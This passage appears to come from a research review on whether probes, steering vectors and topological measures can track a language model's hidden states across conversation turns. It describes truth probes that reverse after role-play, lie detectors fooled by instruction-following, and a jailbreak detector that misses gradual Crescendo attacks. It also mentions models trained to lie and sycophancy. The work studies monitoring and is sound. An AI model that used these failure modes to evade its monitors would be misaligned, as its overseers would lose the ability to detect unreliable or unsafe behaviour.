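Path statistics are most useful if the earlier part of a path adds information beyond the latest message. A regression by Lu and colleagues casts doubt on whether it does. They embedded about 15,000 user messages and used each to predict the model's next position on the Assistant Axis. The latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in position, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on where it was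 before.

If that is right, a conversation's path depends largely on what the user asks. A model could move far from its default after an emotional message and return fully after a request for code. Step lengths and spread would measure how varied the user's messages are, which anyone could estimate from the transcript without access to hidden states.

A path with no memory could easily produce both numbers. Suppose the projection is always 8 after a practical message and 2 after an emotional one, so the latest message predicts the position perfectly. If the user switches between the two kinds once every ten turns on average, the projection stays the same on nine turns in ten and rises or falls by 6 on the other. After an emotional message, the projection can't have just risen, but it may have either fallen or stayed at 2. The latest message therefore predicts the change poorly, with an R²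 of only 0.10.

But a path with memory could also produce a low R². If each position were halfway between the previous one and the level suggested by the latest message, the change would depend on both. A regression on the message alone leaves out the previous position, so it can't rule out memory. Predicting each position from both the message and the previous position would test for memory more directly.

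The high R² for position is also weaker evidence than it looks. The four kinds of conversation ended at different levels on the axis, and the kind is easy to identify from a message's embedding. An earlier message from the same conversation might therefore predict the position nearly as well as the latest one.

Defenders of path statistics can also reply that the user's message depends on what came before, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. If a model answers a lonely user warmly, the user may disclose more, and that disclosure may move the model further from its default. Earlier turns then affect the path through the user, even if the model responds only to the latest message. This indirect effect can be just as useful for monitoring, but for understanding the model, it matters whether the history acts through the new message or directly on the hidden states.

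Separating the two requires keeping the message fixed and varying the history. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They arranged questions so that similar ones followed each other, and recorded whether each answer showed a given behaviour: a refusal, a factual error or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then added the probability that a behaviour present in one answer is present in the next to the probability that a behaviour absent from one answer is absent from the next. If each answer were independent of the previous one, the sum would be 1. Across three open models, it averaged 1.31, and for refusal it was almost 1.6.

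Much of this persistence may come from the questions, since a harmful question in these sequences usually follows another harmful one. When Simhi and colleagues held the question fixed on Llama 3.1 8B and compared histories that ended with and without the behaviour, the sums were only 1.03 to 1.20, including 1.17 and 1.05 for the two sets of refusal questions. Memory therefore seems to have a real but modest effect when the question is the same.

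Distance alone can mislead, because two regions of hidden-state space can be far apart even when the model moves freely between them. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviours with a wider angle between the average "present" and "absent" states tended to persist more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They call this a "geometric trap". But when they shuffled the questions so that consecutive topics were unrelated, the angles stayed about the same while the persistence largely disappeared.

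The strongest evidence that hidden states retain information about earlier turns is still the jailbreak experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which the same reply produced different hidden states depending on the turns before it. Their classifier used the whole state rather than a projection onto the Assistant Axis. The model may therefore encode the conversation's history in directions that the axis doesn't measure. If so, the regression by Lu and colleagues would underestimate how much the full state depends on earlier turns.

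## Whether a direction keeps its meaning through a conversation

Researchers usually fit a linear probe once and apply the same weights at every turn. This works only if the property they want to measure stays along the same direction. If hidden states also carry the conversation's history, the same score could mean different things at turn 1 and turn 10. Lampinen and colleagues tested this for factual truth in Gemma 3 27B and found that a probe's readings could reverse within a few turns.

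### Measuring factuality after each turn

They used yes/no questions, with "Yes" correct about as often as "No". Some were generic questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, or about the model's identity. Others were about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", where qualia are subjective experiences. At successive points in a conversation, they appended a question and an answer, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. This gave them a state for both the true and the false answer, regardless of which the model would have chosen.

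They fitted the probe on generic questions with no conversation before them, to predict whether an answer was factually correct. Its score for an answer is φ = w·h + b. For a set of questions, they compute a margin,

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the other one. The constant b cancels, so a conversation that raises both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged. A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe ranks false answers above true ones. The scores below are invented.

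| Question | Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | No (factual) | 3 | 3 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Yes | −2 | −1 |
| Do you experience qualia? | No (labelled factual) | 2 | −1 |
| Do you experience qualia? | Yes | −1 | 2 |

The margin is 5 + 3 = 8 before the conversation and 4 − 3 = 1 after it. The total is still positive even though the second question's contribution has changed from 3 to −3, so it makes sense to compute separate margins for generic questions and for questions about the conversation's subject, as Lampinen and colleagues do.

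The first test was a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples of reversed answers. By the end, the margin on generic questions was negative, and a similar probe for ethics had also reversed. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent.

This result may arise because the probe learned to recognise the answer the model is expected to give instead of the true one, since the two are the same in ordinary contexts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a simple game. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true and expected answers always match with allies, so examples from allies alone can't show which one a probe measures.

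In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to every rival, a probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, meaning its ranking was almost completely reversed. A probe fitted on both groups scored 1.000, so the truth was still linearly readable. However, the game's prompt includes the true bit, so the second probe may be reading a retained copy of it.

Lampinen and colleagues used much the same remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, labelled by their true answers, and used this more robust probe for the rest of their main experiments.

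### Which answers reverse

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published conversation about a model's consciousness. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin on generic questions stayed positive while the margin on the conversation's own subject became negative. Gemma's accuracy shows a similar contrast:

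| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong, and the probe tended to score those wrong answers as more factual than the correct ones. A monitor based on this probe would therefore have failed on the questions where the model had become unreliable.

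The generic questions are stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer using, among other criteria, how well the probe separated generic questions in these same conversations. But the contrast between generic and subject-specific questions also appeared at the other layers where factuality was readable, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the contrast.

The reversal also didn't depend on who had written the conversation. When the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the margin changed in a similar way. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the reading swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

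A single exchange could also undo part of the change. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added a request to review the earlier replies and a reply criticising them. The margin on chakra questions moved substantially back towards the true answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic questions also shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly.

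Stories had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the states reflect the role the model is playing, rather than a lasting change in what it believes. The two-sided argument is good evidence for this, because a lasting change of belief would not reverse with every message.

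The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Size may matter, or the smallest model may make less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, so the longer test had no reliable baseline.

### Role-play that leaves the probe alone

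Role-play doesn't always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a truth probe to score false statements the figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. A system prompt, or up to 32 biographical questions and answers, changed what the model said. The probe scored the figure's beliefs slightly higher than other falsehoods on the same topics, but not within the range of true statements.

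Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers. This probably doesn't explain their different results, because Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with a method that puts the statement in the model's turn. The models and subjects also differed, and in the chakra conversation the model built up its claims over several turns. Some of the consciousness questions are also a poor test of factuality, since philosophers disagree about the answers.

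How far context turns a direction also depends on the layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the direction from a statement's false completion to its true one with and without a document placed before the statement. In four models, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, though they never coincided. In three of the four, the angle grew again in later layers. Documents that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the direction further than documents that agreed with it. The study used documents rather than dialogues, but its results suggest that a probe at a middle layer is most likely to keep working when the context changes.

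### Steering after the reading has changed

A steering vector depends on the same assumption as a probe. To test it, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction, at the token before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "Yes". Adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on the chakra questions when there was no prior conversation, but towards "No" after the chakra conversation. The consciousness conversation caused no such reversal, so a steering vector that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

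If a direction used to correct persona drift reversed like this, steering meant to restore the default character would push the model further from it, which is worse than having no effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested factuality and ethics, but not the Assistant Axis, the direction Lu and colleagues use to track drift, so it is still unknown whether that axis can reverse.

The steering experiment also doesn't show that the reversed factuality direction causes the wrong answers, because it used a different direction at a different token. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and concepts, and that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. They haven't identified the mechanism behind the reversals.

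### A fixed reference for jailbreaks

GradSafe, a jailbreak detector that uses gradients instead of hidden states, has related problems. It pairs a prompt with a reply beginning "Sure" and computes how small changes to certain weights would affect the model's loss on those words. It then takes the cosine similarity between this gradient and a fixed average gradient from known unsafe prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applied GradSafe to windows of one or more user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation.

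With three-message windows on Llama 3.1 8B, the detector separated 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks from synthetic benign conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when 2,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection replaced the synthetic ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7 percent of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9 percent of the real ones.

This drop came from changing the benign conversations, since the attacks and their scores were the same in both comparisons. The synthetic benign conversations were mostly two turns long and free of sensitive subjects, which made the task too easy. The drop therefore doesn't show that the unsafe direction changed its meaning.

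Scoring each message alone gave an AUROC of 0.81 against WildChat, but scoring all the user messages together lowered it to 0.74. Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages dilute the unsafe signal. But on Qwen2.5 7B, every setting was close to chance and the full history did best, so dilution can't be a general rule.

The detector failed on 149 successful attacks generated with Crescendo, which escalates gradually. Its AUROC was 0.50 for single messages, no better than chance, and 0.31 for three-message windows, where attacks usually scored as safer than ordinary conversations. But the detector never received the model's replies, where the harmful content of these attacks typically appears. That could explain the failure at least as well as a change in the direction's meaning. Building the reference from multi-turn attacks didn't help, although that test had only 20 attacks and 20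 benign conversations.

### Refitting the probe and adding directions

Supporters of linear methods can reply that a probe for conversations should be trained on conversations. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tried this with a different property, whether the user has given enough information for the model to answer. In three of four models, probes trained on single questions had AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers when applied to dialogue. Probes trained on dialogue states reached 0.925 to 0.935 across all four. The direction learned from dialogue was 57 to 81 degrees away from the space spanned by the directions learned from single questions.

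Refitting therefore worked, but the hidden states added little information beyond the transcript. A classifier that used only the words of the user's messages scored 0.91. Among states at the same turn number, this classifier scored 0.79 and the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) supports the idea behind refitting. It found that when the task changes, hidden states still carry information about whether an answer is correct, but the relationship between the states and correctness shifts.

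Refitting the probe at every turn would make it unclear whether a change in score came from the hidden states or from the new probe. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B a series of system prompts for the secret-bit game. When he refitted the probe for each of 14 prompts, its AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For tracking a conversation, it seems better to fit one probe on a wide mixture of contexts and keep it fixed.

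The best evidence for that approach comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models play characters who deny established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, two earlier probes scored 0.86 and 0.90 when each answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.44 and 0.33 when the answers shared one. Most of the earlier probes seemed to detect whether an answer followed instructions as well as whether it was true, since all but one scored below chance when the true answer broke an instruction.

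They trained their own probe on simple facts, negated facts, and questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the same test and never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models, including Gemma 3 27B, whose readings reversed in the chakra conversation.

These results are hard to reconcile because Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on deliberately reversed answers. Von Klinski and colleagues used more varied statements, read the token that ends the reply rather than the word "Yes" or "No", and tested only single-turn exchanges. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would show whether broader training is enough or whether several turns of role-play cause a different kind of change.

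Researchers can also follow several directions at once. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded three models playing 30 invented characters over 15 turns. They found ten directions that helped distinguish the characters. The share of the states' squared length in these directions varied by at most 0.7 percentage points from turn to turn.

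This stability doesn't show that the directions kept their meaning, because the share is computed from squared coordinates and would be the same if every direction flipped. Sun and colleagues also measured how well the characters could be told apart within these ten directions. In two of the three models, this measure changed over the conversation by more than 0.03, the limit they had set in advance.

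Their comparison with ordinary distances is stronger evidence against the rival views. A linear probe identified the characters with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.97, while a nearest-neighbor search by cosine similarity reached only 0.56 to 0.77. Euclidean distance gave similar results. A model's character can therefore be easy to read with a linear probe even if it has little effect on which states are close together. This matters for barcodes because they depend entirely on distances between states.

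### What a barcode would show

A barcode has no positive or negative end, so it can't reverse as a probe's reading can. If a conversation rotated all the hidden states together, the barcode would have an advantage, because it would stay the same while a fixed probe could fail. Lampinen and colleagues found a different kind of change, in which the chakra answers reversed along the probe's direction but the generic ones stayed in order. A shared rotation that reversed the chakra answers should have reversed the generic ones too.

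Suppose the true answers to two chakra questions have states (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the false ones (−2, 0) and (−2, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives a margin of 4 + 4 = 8. If the conversation makes the true and false answers swap states, the margin becomes −8. The four points are the same as before, so their barcode doesn't change, even though the probe's direction now has the opposite meaning. Separate barcodes for the true and false answers wouldn't detect the swap either, because each group is still a pair of points at distance 1.

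Real answers would not swap positions so exactly, so the barcode would probably change a little. But the change still couldn't show whether the cause was a reversal, a new subject or a longer context. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) used the total length of the bars as a baseline and reports that it often missed finer geometric differences.

A longer context alone can change the shape of a cloud. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states from many texts at the same position and found that their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, grew steadily with position. In higher dimensions, neighbouring points tend to lie further apart, so H0 bars might end later at turn 12 than at turn 2 even if the model had not drifted. Comparing drifted and undrifted conversations at the same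 turn would avoid this problem.

A classifier trained on barcodes does use labels, and it can fail in the same way as a probe. Fay and colleagues found that prompt injection made loops form later in Mistral 7B, but training the model to underperform made them form earlier in its later layers. A classifier trained to flag late loops would misclassify the second case. Methods that don't use labels can also fail. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, and after a conversation it often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

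Lubana and colleagues show that a standard sparse autoencoder assumes that the features at each token are independent of those at earlier tokens and that the number of active features stays roughly constant. Neither assumption holds for real hidden states. The preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80 percent of the variance in a state. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part.

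On chat data, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the model's and followed a much smoother path. Its tortuosity, a measure of how much a path winds, was about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the new part and for standard sparse autoencoders. Some of that smoothness comes from the method itself, which constructs the predictable part as a weighted average over earlier tokens. Lubana and colleagues measured the paths on a two-dimensional map and used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, which mostly covered a single turn. Still, the predictable part could be a better input for topology than the raw states, since it would vary less with the wording from token to token.

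## What topology has shown across layers, training steps and reasoning steps

The closest evidence comes from studies of sequences other than conversation turns. Researchers have compared activation clouds from layer to layer and from one training checkpoint to the next, and have computed barcodes for the steps of a model's written reasoning. Different things stay fixed in these sequences than in a dialogue.

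| Sequence | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | the prompts and the model | how many layers have processed each prompt |
| Training checkpoints | the prompts | the model's weights |
| Reasoning steps | the model and the problem | the text, which the model writes |
| Turns of a conversation | the model | the text, which the user and the model write |

When the prompts are fixed, each point has a counterpart at the next step, and any change in its position comes from the model. But each new conversation turn adds text, so the shape of the point cloud can change even if the model processes each message as it would in a new chat.

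### Early results on smaller networks

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort points into two classes. After every layer, they used persistent homology to estimate each class's Betti numbers, which count its clusters, loops and cavities. In one example, a class started as five separate disks inside a square, and the network merged them into one cluster. Across more than 10,000 experiments on real and simulated data, well-trained networks nearly always reduced each class to a single cluster without loops or cavities. Early layers mainly stretched and moved the points, and most of the simplification came later.

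How quickly networks simplified the data's topology depended on the function that each neuron applies to its input. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can map a whole region to one point, and networks with ReLU simplified the topology quickly. The hyperbolic tangent gives different inputs different outputs, so it can't merge two clusters in exact arithmetic. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that it merges them in practice only because computers round numbers.

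According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), Wheeler and colleagues used a different measure of complexity, and their observations contradicted the earlier finding of a layer-by-layer decline. In any case, training rewards a classifier for gathering each class in one place, and nothing comparable pushes the states of a conversation together, so a fall in the number of loops from turn to turn would need another explanation.

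Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, studied a network's weights instead of its hidden states. They treated the neurons of two neighbouring layers as points and added the connections between them from the strongest to the weakest, recording the strength at which clusters merged. With the weights scaled so that the largest has size 1, a merger at strength w contributes 1 − w, and the neural persistence of the layer is

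NP = ((1 − w₁)^p + (1 − w₂)^p + …)^(1/p).

The measure uses only H0. It tends to grow as a network learns, so a developer can stop training when it stops growing, without setting aside examples for validation. On a collection of clothing images, this rule stopped training about half a pass through the data earlier than the usual rule, and accuracy was 0.08 percentage points lower on average.

Five years later, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) tested what neural persistence measures in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*. They shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys any pattern of connections but keeps the same set of values. Beyond the first layer, the shuffling hardly changed neural persistence. In deep networks, neural persistence was roughly equivalent to the variance of the weights, which is much easier to compute. Using the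 variance instead of neural persistence to decide when to stop training added two epochs on average and gave slightly higher accuracy.

Rieck and colleagues had also tried a simple alternative, a stopping rule based on the overall size of the weights, but it never stopped training. They took this as a sign that topology captured something hidden among the weights. What the experiment seemed to show therefore depended on the choice of baseline.

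Neural persistence can't track a dialogue, because its value would be the same at every turn if the model's weights don't change. The shuffling control is still useful for dialogue, because it can reveal when a topological measure is a proxy for a simpler one.

### Following loops from layer to layer

Separate barcodes for layers 9 and 10 may each contain a loop, but they can't show whether it is the same loop. Zigzag persistence can determine this because its filtration can lose connections as well as gain them.

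Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, applied this to the last-token states of a fixed set of prompts. At each layer ℓ, they linked every prompt to its nearest neighbours and filled in triangles and larger groups as in a Vietoris–Rips complex. This gives a complex K_ℓ. Between two layers, they inserted the part that both complexes share:

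K₁ ⊇ (K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊆ K₂ ⊇ (K₂ ∩ K₃) ⊆ K₃ ⊇ …

Moving from a layer to the part it shares with the next layer removes connections, and moving on to the next layer adds new ones. A loop that survives both moves counts as the same loop. Its bar runs from the layer where it appears to the layer where it disappears, so the bar's length now measures how many layers the loop lasts instead of its size.

Suppose prompts A, B, C and D form a ring at layers 1 and 2. At layer 3, A and C become neighbours, so two triangles fill the ring, while E, F, G and H form a new ring. Every layer has one loop, so counting loops per layer would show no change. Zigzag persistence gives each ring its own bar. The first bar begins at layer 1 and ends at layer 3, and the second begins at layer 3. Unlike an ordinary barcode, the result depends on the order of the layers' point clouds.

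Gardinazzi and colleagues studied four models with 32 layers each: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They mostly used 16 sets of 500 film-review prompts, linked each prompt to four neighbours, and focused on loops, which were far more common than other features. They divide the path through a model into four phases. In the early layers, many loops form and soon break as prompts quickly change neighbours. Loops that form in the middle layers last longest. Between the middle and late layers, the model adjusts the arrangement of prompts only slightly. In the last two or three layers, many new loops form as the model prepares its output. The other datasets, which included code and mathematics problems, gave similar curves.

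To check this account, the researchers removed blocks of five adjacent layers and tested the models on Winogrande, puzzles about what an ambiguous word refers to. Without the early layers, performance was close to chance. Performance recovered as the removed block moved past the middle of the model, stayed level, and dropped again at the end. This pattern agrees with the four phases, though it doesn't show that loops are needed to find them.

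They then used zigzag persistence to decide which layers to remove. For each layer, they calculated the share of its loops that also existed at each other layer and at every layer in between, then averaged these shares, giving nearby layers more weight. They removed the layers where this average was within 10 percent of its maximum. They also removed the same number of layers using two existing methods, which instead measure how similar a model's states are at different layers. These two methods chose the same layers as each other, so the table shows their results in one column.

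| Model | Test | All layers | Zigzag pruning | Similarity pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | MMLU | 45.74 | 37.38 | 43.95 |
| Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 58.54 | 44.71 | 42.78 |
| Llama 2 | Winogrande | 74.43 | 68.67 | 67.72 |
| Llama 3 | MMLU | 65.07 | 53.44 | 53.44 |
| Llama 3 | HellaSwag | 61.37 | 41.60 | 41.60 |
| Llama 3 | Winogrande | 77.10 | 70.00 | 70.00 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 62.40 | 53.17 | 38.20 |
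| Mistral | HellaSwag | 62.83 | 36.67 | 34.45 |
| Mistral | Winogrande | 77.35 | 66.50 | 63.76 |
| Pythia | HellaSwag | 49.70 | 31.43 | 34.96 |
| Pythia | Winogrande | 63.30 | 55.71 | 58.09 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. Zigzag pruning did better in five comparisons, worse in three and equally well in three. Gardinazzi and colleagues call the results comparable, which seems fair. Nearly all of the advantage comes from Mistral on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Over the other ten comparisons, zigzag pruning was about half a percentage point worse on average. Loops that last across layers therefore carry about as much information as similarity does about which layers a model needs.

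Zigzag persistence needs the same points at every step, which a single conversation with one state per turn doesn't provide. A researcher could let each point stand for a whole conversation and link the conversations whose states are closest at a given turn. A long bar would mean that a group of conversations kept the same neighbours for many turns. However, a user can separate two neighbours between turns by changing the subject, whereas only the model can separate them between layers. There is also no reason to expect the four phases over a conversation, since they seem to reflect how the model turns one input into one output.

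### Following a model through fine-tuning

Training is a closer parallel to persona drift, because it can change a model's character. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3-mini 3.8B and Mistral 7B. Phi-3-mini had already learned to follow instructions, while the others were base models. They trained each model in three separate runs, one on replies that people had preferred for being helpful, one on replies preferred for being harmless, and one on a mixture. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

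The researchers saved checkpoints every 50 or 100 steps over training runs of 300 or 400 steps, and also every five steps near the start. At each checkpoint, they gave the model the same 750 prompts, in three groups of 250, and recorded the last token's state at five layers. The states from each group formed a separate point cloud. Most of the results below concern harmful requests at the fourth of the five layers.

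They call the Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of two consecutive checkpoints the topological velocity, v_t, and measure how much of the movement comes early with

C = (sum of v_t in the first third of training) / (sum of all v_t).

For example, if six successive velocities are 1, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, then C is 5/10, or 0.5. At a constant speed, C would be 0.33.

In all four models, the velocity rose, peaked and fell near the start of training. The peak came around step 20 in Gemma and within the first ten steps in Phi-3-mini and Mistral. To check that this pattern depended on the order of the checkpoints, the researchers shuffled them and recalculated the velocities and C. The real order gave a significantly higher C in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training aim, the exception being Gemma trained to be helpful (p = 0.12). When they repeated early training with three random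 seeds on three of the models, the curves were nearly identical.

This is good evidence that the cloud changes shape most at the beginning of fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that topology is useful, since the cloud's centre and spread showed the same early change. The timing is also not very surprising, because training often changes a model fastest at the start.

The three aims are harder to tell apart than the study's abstract suggests. During the early burst, they were statistically indistinguishable in every model with repeated runs (p between 0.92 and 0.998). By the end of training, some H1 statistics differed substantially between aims. But the repeated runs covered only the early part of training, so each aim had only one run to the end, and two runs with the same aim might also have differed by then. All three aims mostly moved the barcode statistics in the same direction, and training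 for harmlessness usually moved them furthest.

Fine-tuning lowered the persistence entropy of H0 in the three base models and raised it in Phi-3-mini. Malhotra and colleagues attribute the difference to Phi-3-mini's earlier instruction tuning. Since it was the only model in the study that had already been instruction-tuned, the cause could just as well be something else about it.

In the three base models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3 percent throughout training, although the barcodes changed. In the fourth model, Phi-3-mini, it rose to between 8 and 40 percent, depending on the aim. A developer who counted only refusals would therefore have seen almost no change in the base models. The measure is coarse, however, since one or two refusals out of 60 prompts account for the whole 2 to 3 percent.

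A finer measure of behaviour, the model's next-token probabilities, did show the change. The researchers compared these probabilities at consecutive checkpoints. In four of nine comparisons they shifted most at the same checkpoint as the barcodes, and in the other five they did so one checkpoint later, a delay of at most five training steps. Topology seems to have detected a change that refusal rates missed, but the output probabilities would have revealed it at nearly the same time.

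The velocity calculation and the shuffling test would be easy to apply to turns, but an early peak would be much harder to interpret. The context roughly doubles between turns 1 and 2, but grows by only about 7 percent between turns 14 and 15. Hidden states might therefore change most at the start of every conversation, whether or not the model drifts.

The velocity between turns would also be above zero even without drift, because a hundred conversations contain different messages at turn 7 and turn 8, which would make their barcodes differ. In training, the same prompts produce the same cloud if a step changes nothing, so the velocity is zero. Asking the model the same questions after every turn, as Lampinen and colleagues did to test their factuality probe, would solve this problem. Only the preceding conversation would then change between measurements, as only the model changes between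 training steps.

### The shape of written reasoning

Like a conversation turn, each reasoning step adds new text. In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight models solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. They split each solution into steps, usually sentences, and used a separate model, all-mpnet-base-v2, to turn each step into a text embedding. Each solution became a cloud of these embeddings, with one point per step, rather than a cloud of the solving model's hidden states.

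The researchers wanted to predict how closely a solution followed one written by an expert. They matched the steps of the two solutions with an algorithm that biologists use to compare genetic sequences, and scored the match by the average similarity of the paired steps. They tried to predict this score from 28 barcode statistics and, as a baseline, from six graph statistics, such as whether the solution returns to an earlier idea and how many links separate its ideas.

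Averaged over the models, the barcode statistics explained 23.6 percent of the variance in the score, compared with 6.4 percent for the graph statistics. Most of that gap comes from the larger number of barcode predictors. With 180 solutions per model, 25 random predictors would explain about 14 percent. After a standard correction for the number of predictors, the averages were 11.2 and 3.2 percent, and the barcode statistics still did better in seven of the eight models.

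The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, the length of the solution. The barcode statistics include length through the number of H0 bars, while the graph statistics don't include it directly, so length alone might account for part of the advantage. The score and the barcodes also come from the same embeddings, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that a different embedding model or way of splitting the text could create or remove loops without any change in the logic. They didn't test whether the barcodes predict correct answers.

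Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, did look at correct answers. They compared three ways of prompting a model to reason: in a single chain of steps, in a tree with alternative branches, and in a graph whose branches can merge again. They used the same embedding model as Tan and colleagues, but added numbers to each embedding to encode the step's place in the chain, tree or graph. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini gave these results:

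| Form of reasoning | Correct answers | Average clusters | Average loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.0% | 2.05 | 0.080 |
| Tree | 75.5% | 3.60 | 0.265 |
| Graph | 79.0% | 5.20 | 0.700 |

Accuracy and the number of loops rise together, and Li and colleagues conclude that richer structure goes with better reasoning. But much of that structure comes from the added numbers, which encode each step's position in the graph. A graph with merging branches has cycles, so encoding these positions makes loops in the point cloud likely. The loop counts in the table therefore partly reflect the form of reasoning that the researchers asked for.

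The relationship is also inconsistent. On MMLU with GPT-3.5 Turbo, graph reasoning had ten times as many loops as a chain but slightly lower accuracy, 52.9 percent against 54.5. Keeping only the path that led to the final answer reversed the correlation, so that more loops went with lower accuracy. The number of loops also predicted accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the time taken. Longer exploration produces more steps and gives a model more chances to find the answer, which could explain the pattern even if topology plays no role.

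The method would work on a dialogue almost unchanged, since each message could replace a reasoning step. But it would describe only the transcript, like the embeddings Ko and Geiping used to follow debates. Encoding the turn number in each point would carry the same risk as encoding the reasoning structure. If the added numbers were large compared with the differences between messages, every conversation would look like a line.

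### Raw states and sparse features

Some practitioners doubt that topology reveals much when applied to raw hidden states. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a group that applies TDA to neural networks, reports that analyzing a language model's weights or activations directly "yields limited insights". The group had more success with image networks. In the first two layers of one of these, the neurons' weights lay around a circle, and position on the circle corresponded to the direction in which brightness changed across a patch of the image.

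The group applied Mapper to the features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Mapper produces a graph instead of a barcode. It covers the data with overlapping sets, draws a node for each set, and links two nodes if their sets share points. Neighbouring nodes often had related meanings. One path led from phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", through verbs such as "connect" and "link", to phrases such as "in conjunction with".

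The LessWrong post gives no measurements to support its judgement of raw activations, so it is best read as a report of experience. It doesn't contradict Malhotra and colleagues or Fay and colleagues, who found consistent differences in raw states. They asked whether two point clouds differ in shape, while the LessWrong group wanted to know what the parts of a shape mean. Detecting jailbreaks might require only finding a difference in shape, but explaining persona drift would also require knowing what that difference means.

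Unlike the states, the graph of features would stay the same at every turn of a conversation, because the autoencoder's dictionary is fixed. Only the set of active features would change. A researcher could mark the active features on the graph after each reply and see whether they moved from one region to another. Unlike a bar in a barcode, each region would have a visible position and words already attached to it. The weak point is the independence assumption that Lubana and colleagues identified in standard autoencoders, since such a study would be trying to follow the conversation's history.

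## Whether topology beats simpler measurements on the same data

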